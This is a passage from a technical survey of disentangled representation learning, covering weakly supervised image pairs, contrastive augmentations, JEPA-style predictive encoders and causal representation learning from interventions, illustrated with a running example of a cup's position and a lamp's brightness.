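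The threshold can also be wrong. If every factor has changed, the algorithm still treats the coordinate that changed least as shared, unless all the values of δ are equal. The rule can therefore find the wrong k even when the encoder is disentangled, if factors change by very different amounts, although Locatello and colleagues say that it always finds the correct k for such an encoder. If the cup also turns, changing a third coordinate by 0.2, that coordinate's δ is 2, far below the threshold of 6.25, so the algorithm treats it as shared.

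### The experiments with pairs

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs had clearly higher disentanglement scores, even when the number of factors that changed between the two images varied at random. They were still competitive with the best unsupervised models, which the researchers chose using labels. A β of 1, which adds no extra penalty, usually worked best.

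The pairs also helped with choosing a model. In the 2019 experiment, no label-free quantity reliably identified the good models. Among models trained on pairs, those with lower reconstruction error tended to be better disentangled and to predict the factors more accurately. They also tended to predict better when the training and test images differed systematically, for instance when only the training images showed red objects.

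Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed between the paired images. Labeling exactly which factor had changed generally improved results on MPI3D, the photographs of a robot arm. But when several factors had changed and the label identified only one, methods that relied on the label did much worse.

All these pairs came from data sets with known factors. The researchers chose which factors to redraw and then looked up the matching image, so their list of factors determined what could change, even though their method was not given the list. They left data with unobserved factors to future work.

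### Which supervision guarantees what

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had already studied pairs of images where the learner knows which factors they share. They split disentanglement into two properties. A code is *consistent* for brightness if the brightness coordinate changes only when brightness does. It is *restricted* for brightness if a change in brightness alone affects no other coordinate. In the code (p, p + b), turning up the lamp changes only the second coordinate, so the code is restricted for brightness, but moving the cup changes that coordinate too, so the code is not consistent for brightness.

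| What the learner receives | Guarantee for brightness |
|---|---|
| The brightness of each photograph | Consistency |
| Pairs that share brightness, with everything else redrawn | Consistency |
| Pairs with a note of which photograph has the brighter lamp | Consistency |
| Pairs that differ only in brightness | Restrictiveness |

These guarantees assume that the model matches the distribution of the data and the side information. They must also hold for every generating process in the class under study, so a method can't rely on a helpful inductive bias. The factors don't have to be independent. Someone who labels only the cup's position may therefore end up with (p, p + b), where the second coordinate still changes with the cup's position.

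Shu and colleagues also prove rules for combining guarantees. If some pairs share position and brightness, and others share brightness and the direction of the cup's handle, the code is consistent for brightness, the factor that both kinds of pair share. Consistency for every factor is equivalent to full disentanglement, and so is restrictiveness for every factor.

Shu and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theory. Pairs or rankings that covered every factor gave consistently high scores across five data sets. But in 864 models trained for one property of one factor, the two properties were strongly correlated, although in theory neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive bias. They think this is why earlier researchers wrongly believed that labels for one factor were enough to disentangle it.

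Given this distinction, Locatello and colleagues claim too much in their proof when they say that pairs with one fixed set of shared factors separate those factors completely from the rest. Let r be the direction of the handle, and suppose that every pair shares only brightness, b. If p and r are independent standard Gaussians, a code could store b in one coordinate and rotate p and r by an angle that depends on b. This code fits the pairs perfectly, yet turning up the lamp can change all three coordinates. The theorem does not need this claim, because its condition on S supplies several kinds of pair, and Shu and colleagues' rule for combining them gives consistency for each factor.

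### Who took the pairs

Suppose each pair consists of film frames taken a second apart, and the cup often slides between them but the lamp never changes. Both frames in a pair have the same brightness, so the brightness coordinate does not depend on the cup's position. The other coordinate may still depend on the lamp, as in the code (p + b, b), where p is the cup's position and b is the brightness. If p and b are independent and the decoder is smooth, the percentile argument rules out this code. If p and b are correlated, the code remains possible, and the coordinate that an engineer reads as the cup's position will change when the lamp dims, even if the cup stays still.

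Alternatively, the photographer might take one picture before and one after each visit by an employee who always moves the cup and resets the lamp together. Other pairs show only the handle turning. These pairs separate the handle's direction from the other two factors, but they never show the position p changing without the brightness b. At most, they recover a two-coordinate block that mixes position and brightness, and a rotation within the block still fits every pair. Photographing more visits this way will not separate the two factors, because each pair records the employee's two actions as one change. The same limit applies when engineers make pairs by editing a photograph or intervening in the scene, if the edits or interventions always change the same two factors together.

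## How augmentations decide what an encoder ignores, 2020 to 2026

Most collections of photographs do not come in pairs, but an engineer can make pairs by randomly altering each photograph, for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or shifting the colours. These alterations are *augmentations*. *Contrastive learning* trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of one photograph and different codes to different photographs. The alterations act on pixels, so the engineer can make the pairs without knowing the factors.

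### The contrastive loss

Two altered copies of one photograph, x and x̃, form a *positive pair*. Copies of M other photographs, x₁ to x_M, serve as *negatives*. If every code f(x) has length one, the dot product of two codes is the cosine of the angle between them. The most common loss, called InfoNCE, is the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ) ) ],

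where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in angle. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and that 1,000 negatives all have codes at right angles to f(x). The loss is 0.04 if the two copies have the same code, and 2.05 if their codes are 60 degrees apart. The negatives are there to prevent *collapse*, in which the encoder makes all positive pairs match by giving every photograph the same code.

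Encoding a property lowers the loss if the property helps to tell photographs apart and the alterations do not change it. Suppose an engineer randomly brightens or dims each copy of the cup photographs. A code that stores brightness then differs between the two copies of a photograph, which raises the loss, so training favours a code that leaves brightness out.

### When the codes recover the factors

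Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that InfoNCE can recover all the factors if the pairs follow a particular distribution. In their main theorem the list of factors z is a point on a sphere, and the points are spread evenly over it. The second member of a pair has factors z̃ with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, and a larger κ means that the two members are closer together. The decoder must give different images for different factors. The proof has three steps:

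1. As the number of negatives grows, the loss, apart from a constant, approaches the cross-entropy between the true distribution of z̃ given z and a model distribution proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ).
2. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the dot product of two codes must equal the dot product of the factors, up to a constant multiple.
3. A map of the sphere that preserves dot products is a rotation or a reflection.

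The code therefore recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. It is still entangled in general, since a rotation mixes the factors. A second theorem assumes that the factors are spread evenly in a box and that the density of a pair falls off exponentially with a distance such as |p − p̃| + |b − b̃|. The contours of this distance are diamonds with corners along the axes, so a rotation generally changes them, whereas the contours of ordinary distance are circles, which look the same after any rotation. If the loss uses the same distance as the density, the code recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale.

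In simulations with ten factors, a linear predictor recovered 99.4 per cent of the variation in the factors when the assumptions held, and at least 98 per cent in eleven tests that changed the distribution or range of the factors, the pairs or the code. Recovery of the separate factors was less robust. The mean correlation coefficient was 98.6 per cent when the code was confined to a box and the distances matched, but between 44 and 60 per cent when the code was not confined and either the pairs or the loss had the wrong shape. Even linear recovery became far worse when the whole data set was more tightly clustered than the pairs, because positive pairs then looked no more alike than two random photographs.

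The box theorem also implies that the strength of an augmentation sets how much a factor counts in the distance between codes. Suppose that the alterations typically move the cup by s_p and change the brightness by s_b, so that the density of a pair is proportional to exp(−|p − p̃|/s_p − |b − b̃|/s_b). The theorem then applies to the rescaled factors p/s_p and b/s_b, so the code recovers those. If the alterations change brightness ten times as far as position, the code is (p, b/10), up to order, sign and overall scale. Brightness accounts for a large share of the distance when the alterations change it only weakly, and that share falls towards zero as the changes get stronger.

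### Content and style

Zimmermann and colleagues assume that every factor changes at least a little within each pair, but engineers usually choose augmentations to keep some properties of the image exactly the same. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case. It divides the factors into two blocks, z = (c, s). *Content*, c, contains the factors that are always the same in both members of a pair, and *style*, s, contains those that may change, though they need not all change in every pair. Factors may depend on each other both within and across the blocks.

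Their theorem closest to practice concerns an encoder g whose code has as many coordinates as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the codes are spread evenly. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many negatives. The theorem requires a smooth, invertible decoder, factors with a positive density almost everywhere, and a positive chance that each style factor changes, over some range of values. Every encoder that reaches the minimum then gives an invertible function of the content and contains nothing else.

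The proof uses the Darmois construction, which also shows that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general. Applied to the content alone, the construction gives an evenly spread code that is the same for both members of a pair, so the lowest possible loss is attainable. Any other encoder that attains this loss must also give both members the same code. It therefore cannot respond to style, since members that differ in style would then get different codes. Finally, a smooth, evenly spread code that depends only on content must be invertible.

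If the engineer randomly changes the brightness of the cup photographs, position is the content and brightness is the style. If she randomly shifts them sideways instead, the two swap roles. The photographs and the loss are the same in both cases, but the first encoder suits the robot that places cups and the second suits the robot that sets the lighting. Content here means whatever the chosen alterations leave unchanged, not what a picture is about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation "implicitly defines content and style", and add that this matters particularly in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

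The theorem determines less about distances. If position is the only content factor, the code must be its percentile in the training photographs, or one minus the percentile, because no other code is both invertible and evenly spread. The distance in the code between two positions then depends on how many training photographs show the cup between them. With two or more content factors, many codes meet both conditions, and the theorem allows all of them.

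In a simulation with five content factors and five style factors, a flexible predictor recovered content from the code almost perfectly (R² = 1.00) and style hardly at all (R² = 0.07). When style depended on content, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80, because much of the style could then be predicted from the content alone. An encoder can therefore isolate content and still produce a code that is statistically dependent on style.

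The length of the code also affects what it encodes. Codes with fewer coordinates than content factors encoded a mixture of the content. When a code had more coordinates than content factors, the spare ones encoded some style, because this raises the entropy.

### Real alterations and the factors they remove

The factors an augmentation will remove are hard to predict from its name. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images that each show one of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight, in front of a coloured background. They trained encoders with different augmentations, then tried to predict each factor from the code. The table gives accuracy for the kind of object (guessing scores about 0.14) and R² for the other factors.

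| Alterations | Kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
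| Turning the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

As expected, colour distortion removed the background hue, and crops removed position and rotation. None of these augmentations changes the kind of object, such as a teapot or a hare, so it should always count as content. Yet the encoder kept it reliably only when crops and colour distortion were combined. With small crops alone, it encoded only the background hue. The researchers attribute such results to shortcuts. Nearly every crop shows the background, and its hue was probably enough to tell most images apart, so the encoder gained little from learning shapes unless the hue was removed.

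The combination also kept the object's position fairly well (0.69), although crops move objects within the frame. When the researchers rendered a second image with chosen factors changed, instead of altering the first image's pixels, the encoder identified the kind of object every time. The theorem thus works well when someone can change the factors directly. With ordinary augmentations, an engineer has to test an encoder to find out what it ignores.

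### One list of alterations, several tasks

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) concluded in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the best augmentations depend on the task. A system that recognises dogs should ignore the time of day, which a different system might need to estimate. They proved that the best two views of an image share as little information as possible while each still contains everything the image reveals about the task's answer. The code learned from such views keeps what the task needs and leaves out irrelevant detail.

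In one experiment, Tian and colleagues used two patches from the same image as the views and varied the distance between them. Accuracy at classifying objects rose with distance and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. They also used stronger augmentations to reach 73.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, when a leading contrastive method scored 69.3 per cent. These gains are in object recognition, and the formula for the best views contains y, so nobody can apply it before deciding what the code is for. They note that in practice engineers use their knowledge of the subject in place of y.

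Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how adding rotation as an augmentation affects two tasks. They used MoCo, an established contrastive method, to train encoders on about 125,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories, with and without random rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then froze each encoder and trained two linear classifiers on its features. One classified images by which of four orientations they were in, a task where guessing scores 25 per cent. The other identified the object in an upright image.

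| Training | Which way up | Which object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with turned images | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with both copies turned by the same angle | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Leave-one-out method with turned images | 65.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised training | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Adding rotations to the list of augmentations lowered accuracy by nearly 18 percentage points on the orientation task and by 1.6 on the object task. The third row is hard to reconcile with the theory of content and style. If both copies have the same angle, the angle is content and the encoder should keep it, but accuracy on the orientation task hardly recovered. This could be because the theorem guarantees only that some function, possibly a nonlinear one, can recover the content, or because it assumes that training reaches the best possible encoder, which may not have happened here.

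Xiao and colleagues' leave-one-out method attaches several output layers to one shared network. One output must be the same for all augmented copies of an image. Each of the others must respond to one type of augmentation and ignore the rest, so the shared network has to keep information about all of them. Training with rotations and colour changes in this way raised accuracy at identifying 1,010 species from 36.2 to 44.0 per cent, and 200 kinds of bird from 36.7 to 39.6 per cent. On the original 100 categories, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 79.2 per cent.

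No single setting scored best on every test. With rotation as the augmentation, the leave-one-out method scored 34.2 per cent on photographs of objects in unusual positions, above MoCo's 29.2, but 42.7 per cent on images with noise, blur and other damage, below MoCo's 48.2. Using texture randomisation instead of rotation raised the score on damaged images to 51.3 per cent. The method postpones part of the choice of what to ignore, because each later classifier can learn from its own labels which features to use. It doesn't postpone the choice for cropping, flipping and blurring, which had no output of their own in these experiments.

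According to *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), the choice of augmentations also biases an encoder towards some classes over others within a single task, and can change how images cluster. The effect can be much stronger where classes are hard to tell apart by eye. In the paper's example, an encoder trained on cars with the colour removed may be unable to sort them by their original colour. The paper concludes that whether a representation is good depends on the later task, a dependence that self-supervised learning was meant to avoid. A well-chosen combination of augmentations can still work very well, but choosing one takes an expert in the field.

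### Correlation instead of negatives

Some newer methods avoid collapse without negatives. Nonlinear canonical correlation analysis (CCA) trains an encoder for each of two views and makes the two codes as correlated as possible. It also requires each code to be *whitened*, meaning its coordinates have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. This requirement rules out collapse because a constant code has zero variance.

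*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) proves when this recovers the factors. The proof assumes that the factors of the two views are jointly Gaussian and that the code has as many coordinates as there are factors. For the cup and the lamp, let ρ_p be the correlation between the positions in the two views and ρ_b the correlation between the brightnesses, and suppose position and brightness are uncorrelated with each other. The main condition is that the smaller of ρ_p and ρ_b exceeds the square of the larger. Under these conditions, the whitened code equals the whitened factors up to a rotation or reflection.

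The condition is needed because an encoder may also use curved functions of the factors. If the position p has mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.9 between views, then (p² − 1)/√2 also has mean zero and variance one, is uncorrelated with p, and has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 between views. The encoder uses either this function or the brightness b as its second coordinate, depending on which has the higher correlation. If the brightness correlation is 0.85, the encoder uses brightness and recovers both factors. If slightly stronger random changes to the brightness lower its correlation to 0.80, the code (p, (p² − 1)/√2) scores 1.71 in total, against 1.70 for (p, b). The second coordinate then repeats information from the first, and the code no longer contains brightness. A small increase in the strength of one augmentation can therefore remove a factor completely, though a third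 coordinate would restore it.

### Encoders that predict codes

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns by predicting the code of one view from the code of another. The views may be blocks of an image or frames of a video. The system doesn't have to reproduce pixels, so the encoder can discard unpredictable low-level detail, according to *MM-LeJEPA* (2026).

Prediction alone determines little about the code. Sommer and Schilling's argument about stretching a code applies here, and *Social-JEPA* (2026) extends it to any invertible linear map, including one that mixes the factors. Two separately trained models may therefore learn codes that differ by such a map.

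LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, has two training terms, according to *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026). One makes the codes of related views match. The other adds the constraint that the codes overall follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. To check this, the method projects the codes onto many directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve.

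A Gaussian constraint without pairs would not identify the factors, because measure-preserving maps also satisfy it. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a map that rotates each point inside a disc by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The paper applies the map to an evenly filled square, and it also leaves a round Gaussian cloud unchanged.

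Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, show that the pairs remove this freedom. They assume N independent factors with standard Gaussian distributions, and related views whose factors are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. Let h(z) be the code of the image with factors z. Its distribution has to be standard Gaussian, so the expected squared distance between the two codes is

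E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)].

To minimise the distance, training must make each coordinate as strongly correlated across the pair as it can. Any coordinate is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance, and a part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ across the pair. The coordinate's total correlation is therefore

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

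with equality only if the coordinate is linear. At ρ = 0.9, for example, a purely quadratic coordinate reaches only 0.81. The best code is thus linear in the factors, and the Gaussian constraint makes it a rotation or reflection of them.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only Gaussian factors guarantee a linear code. Gaussian factors are the one case linear ICA cannot handle, because it tries to determine the rotation, which they conceal. LeJEPA does not try to determine the rotation. *DSReg* (2026) notes this limit and tries to recover the individual factors without reconstructing the image.

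When simulated factors met the assumptions, a linear predictor recovered more than 99.9 per cent of their variation, for up to 2,048 factors. The researchers also tried natural images, whose true factors nobody knows. Linear classifiers for nine human-annotated properties scored 0.677 with LeJEPA and 0.589 with DINO, an older method trained on the same images. This is evidence that LeJEPA's code is useful for properties people thought worth annotating, but not that it contains all the factors.

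Choosing a Gaussian target is an assumption about the world. A cup's handle can point in any direction, so its angle lies on a circle, and a circle can't fill a Gaussian cloud without distortion. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to curved spaces. If the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and the codes must be too, the best code is again a rotation or reflection of the factors. More generally, recovery requires the factors' coordinates to be the slowest-changing functions of the state, with no curved function changing equally slowly. In the paper's experiments, targets of the wrong shape distorted the factors, and correcting the shape improved recovery when training succeeded. *MM-LeJEPA* derives its target from explicit assumptions about the tasks the code will serve. For data that combine several sources, such as images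 and text, the resulting target is a correlated Gaussian instead of a round one.

### Pairs without hand-made augmentations

Taking pairs of unaltered frames from a film replaces an arbitrary list of image filters with the passage of time, which is a better guide to what changes in the world. But someone still has to decide which frames form a pair, and that decision determines what the encoder ignores. If the lamp follows the same routine every day while staff move the cup about, frames taken at noon on successive days share their brightness but not the position of the cup, so brightness is the content. If the lamp also flickers, frames taken a fraction of a second apart share the cup's position but not their brightness, so position is the content.

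Even with a sensible gap between frames, the objective favours factors that change slowly. Suppose both factors are Gaussian and drift at random, and their correlations over a gap of t minutes are exp(−t/10) for the cup and exp(−t/4) for the lamp. At one minute these are 0.90 and 0.78. The square of the first is 0.82, so a whitened code with two coordinates drops the lamp. Changing the gap does not help, because for correlations of this form Han and colleagues' condition depends only on the two rates. The encoder keeps the lamp only if the lamp changes less than twice as fast as the cup. How slowly a factor changes in the film has no necessary connection with what either robot needs, and a robot that corrects flicker needs the fast-changing factor, which this objective is most likely to discard.

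Real films are less tidy, and the difference can matter a great deal. Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA on pairs of frames from the movements of a simulated two-joint arm under a trained controller. The table shows how strongly each joint's angle was correlated between the paired frames, and how well a linear predictor recovered that angle from the code.

| Frames apart | Correlation, first joint | Correlation, second joint | R², first joint | R², second joint |
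|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

At a gap of two frames, the code held almost no linear information about the second joint. At 16 frames, it represented the second joint better than the first. Nobody had listed either joint as a nuisance. Slowness explains part of the pattern, since the second joint's correlation was below the square of the first's at gaps of two, four and eight frames, and above it at 64. But slowness doesn't explain why the second joint did so well at eight frames, or why the slower joint did worse at 16. The angles were not Gaussian and the arm broke several other assumptions at once, so the experiment shows that the gap matters but not exactly how. When the researchers trained on random Gaussian poses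 of the same arm, R² reached 0.95.

Predicting one part of a photograph from another involves a similar choice, because someone has to set the size of the patches. The lamp brightens the whole picture, while the cup appears in only one place, so brightness is much easier to predict from a randomly chosen patch. The small crops that preserved only the background hue are an extreme example. Larger patches should weaken this effect.

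The length of the code also limits what an encoder can keep. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer coordinates than there were factors, it recovered as many factors well as it had coordinates, and the rest poorly. They say that which factors it keeps "remains open". In their idealised model every factor has the same correlation, so every possible selection has the same loss, and minimising the loss doesn't determine which factors are kept.

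However, such an encoder doesn't have to discard anything. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best code keeps all the factors if they are independent and Gaussian, change at the same rate and are equal in number to the code's coordinates. But a Gaussian constraint gives every factor the same variance in the code, so each factor's weight depends on how much it varied in the training images. If the cup's position p had a standard deviation of 1 and the lamp's brightness b a standard deviation of 0.1, the code would be (p, 10b), up to a rotation or reflection. A unit change in brightness would count ten times as much as a unit change in position because the photographer varied the brightness less.

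## Interventions and actions, 2018 to 2026

When an encoder is trained on augmentations or film frames, someone has to choose which changes it should ignore. Another approach starts from the changes that are possible in the world, and treats two properties as separate factors if one can change while the other stays the same. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* to give what they call the first formal definition of disentanglement.

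### Defining factors by transformations

Higgins and colleagues use the example of a grid on which a single object can move in four directions and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If the object leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. They call these changes in position and colour *symmetries* because the object's identity stays the same. The symmetries form a *group*, which means that any two in succession make another symmetry and that each can be undone. This group splits into three subgroups, one for horizontal position, one for vertical position and one for colour.

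Under the definition, a code is disentangled with respect to a particular way of splitting the group into subgroups if the code divides into parts and each subgroup changes only its own part. A part can have several coordinates, and any choice of axes within it is acceptable. Some properties, such as the orientation of a cup, have to remain a single part of the code. Turning a cup 90 degrees about one axis and then about another leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes do not form independent subgroups.

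However, a group can often be split in more than one way. Suppose the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b can each rise or fall by any amount, ignoring the edges of the table and the limits of the lamp. The obvious split is into changes of p alone and changes of b alone. Another is into changes of p and b by the same amount, and changes of b alone. The second split still covers every change. For example, sliding the cup by 3 is the same as raising both p and b by 3 and then lowering b by 3. Under this split, the code (p, b − p) is disentangled and (p, b) is entangled.

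Higgins and colleagues accept that such mixed splits are possible but do not regard them as "natural". They assume that the structure of the world favours a natural split, suggest that an agent could discover it by acting, and leave the method to future work. The split is therefore a free parameter of their definition, and someone has to set it before using the definition to classify any code.

### What still images leave out

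Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that an agent cannot learn such a representation from still images alone. The definition requires both the code and a description of how each symmetry changes it. For example, repeating an action might turn an object red, green, then blue in one world, and red, blue, then green in another. Both worlds produce the same still images, so the learner needs *transitions*, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

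This theorem is about the effects of actions, and it does not rule out recovering the coordinates from still images. In an experiment with a disc on a plane that wraps around at the edges, a type of VAE trained on still images recovered the disc's two coordinates, up to scale. A second network then used transitions to learn how each action changed those coordinates.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also wanted a code on which every action has a linear effect. This takes four coordinates, because each position has to become a point on a circle that an action can rotate. They learned this code from transitions, and the actions supplied information that the images lacked. But the researchers still specified in advance that the left and right actions could change only two of the four coordinates.

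### Factors that cause one another

Suppose now that a sensor turns up the lamp as the cup moves away, so that b = p + e, where e is the sensor's error, independent of p. Position and brightness are then dependent because position affects brightness. Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover hidden factors like these together with their causal relations. They usually assume a *structural causal model*, in which each factor is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*, which must contain no loops.

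A method that looks for independent coordinates would wrongly favor (p, e) over (p, b) here, because p and e are independent while p and b are not. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) call a code like (p, e) a "spurious ICA solution" in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. Such a code exists for any structural causal model, and a single data set cannot rule it out.

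The remedy is to collect data from several *environments*, which share the same decoder but differ in some of the mechanisms that set the factors. An *intervention* is a change to one or more of these mechanisms. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, distinguish three kinds, from most to least general:

- A *soft* intervention changes how a factor depends on its direct causes, as when someone recalibrates the lamp's sensor.
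- A *perfect* intervention removes that dependence but may leave the factor random, as when a timer that ignores the cup takes over the lamp.
- A *do-intervention* sets the factor to a fixed value, as when someone tapes the dimmer in place.

### A theorem for linear decoders

Squires and colleagues proved that one perfect intervention on each factor is enough under three assumptions:

- The factors follow a structural causal model with linear equations.
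- The measurements are weighted sums of the factors, with the same weights in every environment. There are at least as many measurements as factors, and the weights lose no information.
- The learner has data from one environment without interventions and, for each factor, one environment with a perfect intervention on that factor alone.

The covariances of the measurements then determine the causal graph, the target of each intervention and all the weights. Only the order of the factors remains partly undetermined, and a convention fixes their scale. The factors can be Gaussian, which linear ICA does not allow.

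The argument is short for the cup and the lamp if we replace the camera with two light sensors and assume that p and e are Gaussian, each with variance one.

1. In the ordinary environment, the log density is −½[p² + (b − p)²], apart from a constant. If someone moves the cup about less, so that p has variance 1/4, it becomes −½[4p² + (b − p)²]. The difference is a multiple of p², a single square, so it shows which weighted sum of the readings is p, up to scale.
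2. If a timer sets the lamp, with variance one, the log density is −½[p² + b²]. Its difference from the ordinary one involves two squares, b² and (b − p)². In general, one square means that the target has no causes, and two mean that it has at least one.
3. With the timer running, b is uncorrelated with p. Up to scale, only one weighted sum of the two readings is uncorrelated with p, so that sum must be b.

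The third step fails if all the interventions on the lamp are soft, because the lamp then depends on the cup in every environment. If someone recalibrates the sensor so that b = p/2 + e, a rival factor b − cp changes from (1 − c)p + e to (½ − c)p + e. For almost any c, this looks like a soft intervention on the rival. Squires and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per factor still determines which factors lie upstream of which, but it does not determine the factors themselves.

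### Why each factor needs its own intervention

If someone intervenes on the cup but never on the lamp, the code (p, b − cp) fits both environments for any c. Setting c = 1 gives the spurious code made of position and sensor error. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind, in which a model with one factor causing the other produces exactly the same covariances as one with independent factors.

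Intervening only on the lamp is not enough either. A rival model could use the factors r = b − p/2 and s = 2p + b. In the ordinary environment, r has variance 1.25 and s equals 2r plus independent noise. With the timer running, r still has variance 1.25, but s no longer depends on it. The data therefore look like the result of a perfect intervention on s. Intervening on the cup distinguishes this rival from the true model. When the variance of p falls to 1/4, the variance of r falls to about 1.06 and the slope of s on r falls from 2 to about 1.29. The rival model would therefore have to treat a change to one true mechanism as a change to two of its own.

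Squires and colleagues prove that fewer interventions than factors are not enough in the worst case, though fewer may suffice for particular models and targets. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to cases with more factors than measurements. One perfect intervention per factor is still sufficient in these cases, but the factors must be non-Gaussian because covariances alone no longer determine the answer.

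These guarantees assume exact covariances, and estimating covariances well can take a lot of data. Squires and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with parameters estimated from gene activity in lung cancer cells. The simulations used 1 million to 100 million samples, whereas the original data set contains 90,000 cells.

### Nonlinear decoders

For a camera, the decoder is nonlinear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that two different perfect interventions on each factor are enough to identify the factors if the decoder is smooth and invertible and the causal mechanisms are smooth, with densities that are positive everywhere. The learner has to know how many factors there are and which pairs of environments intervene on the same factor, but not which factor that is.

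The proof compares the probability of the same image in the two environments of a pair. Suppose someone places the cup at random, with an average position of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and a variance of 1 in both. The lamp's mechanism and the decoder are the same in both, so their terms cancel, and the second probability divided by the first is exp(p − ½). Any other model that fits the data must give the same ratio. If the pair also corresponds to two interventions on a single factor in that model, the ratio depends on that factor alone, so the factor must be a function of p.

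For the lamp, however, comparing a timer with the ordinary environment gives a ratio that involves both p and b, because brightness ordinarily depends on the cup, whereas comparing two different timers gives a ratio that involves only b. With just two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could replace the pairs with one intervention on each factor and an ordinary environment, but they needed an extra condition that rules out coincidences between the old and new mechanisms.

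The factors are recovered only up to their order and a smooth rescaling of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that further interventions cannot remove this ambiguity, because every intervention on the true factors corresponds to an equally simple intervention on the rescaled ones. Interventions can therefore separate the cup's position from the lamp's brightness but, like time-contrastive learning, they do not determine the distances between codes.

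### An agent that clicks on things

A robot's data does not usually come sorted into environments, but a robot does have a record of its own actions. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) uses this record as side information. Its learner receives two successive images and a description of the action between them, such as the angles of a robot's joints, but no labels showing which factors the action affected.

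The main assumption is that each factor has exactly two mechanisms, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when the agent does not. Suppose that position and brightness have Gaussian noise of equal variance, and that an interaction raises the average of the factor it affects from 0 to 1. Each factor then has two possible averages, but after a 45-degree rotation each coordinate has three (0, 0.71 and 1.41 for the first; −0.71, 0 and 0.71 for the second). A model that allows only two mechanisms per coordinate cannot fit three averages. The iVAE theorem does not limit the number of mechanisms, so changes in the averages alone could not rule out the rotation there.

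Lippe and colleagues require every factor to have a *distinct interaction pattern*. In any given state, whether the agent affects one factor must not determine whether it affects another. The interactions' effects must also vary enough, either with the factor's value or with the previous state. The factors at any moment must be independent of each other given the previous state and the interactions.

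The number of actions required can be small. Across m actions, each factor has a list of m zeros and ones that records which actions affect it. The list cannot be all zeros or all ones, and it cannot match another factor's list or differ from it in every position. At most 2^(m−1) − 1 factors can meet these conditions, so K factors need ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions if the effects do not depend on the previous state. For 18 factors that is six actions, while an earlier method needs at least 37 settings.

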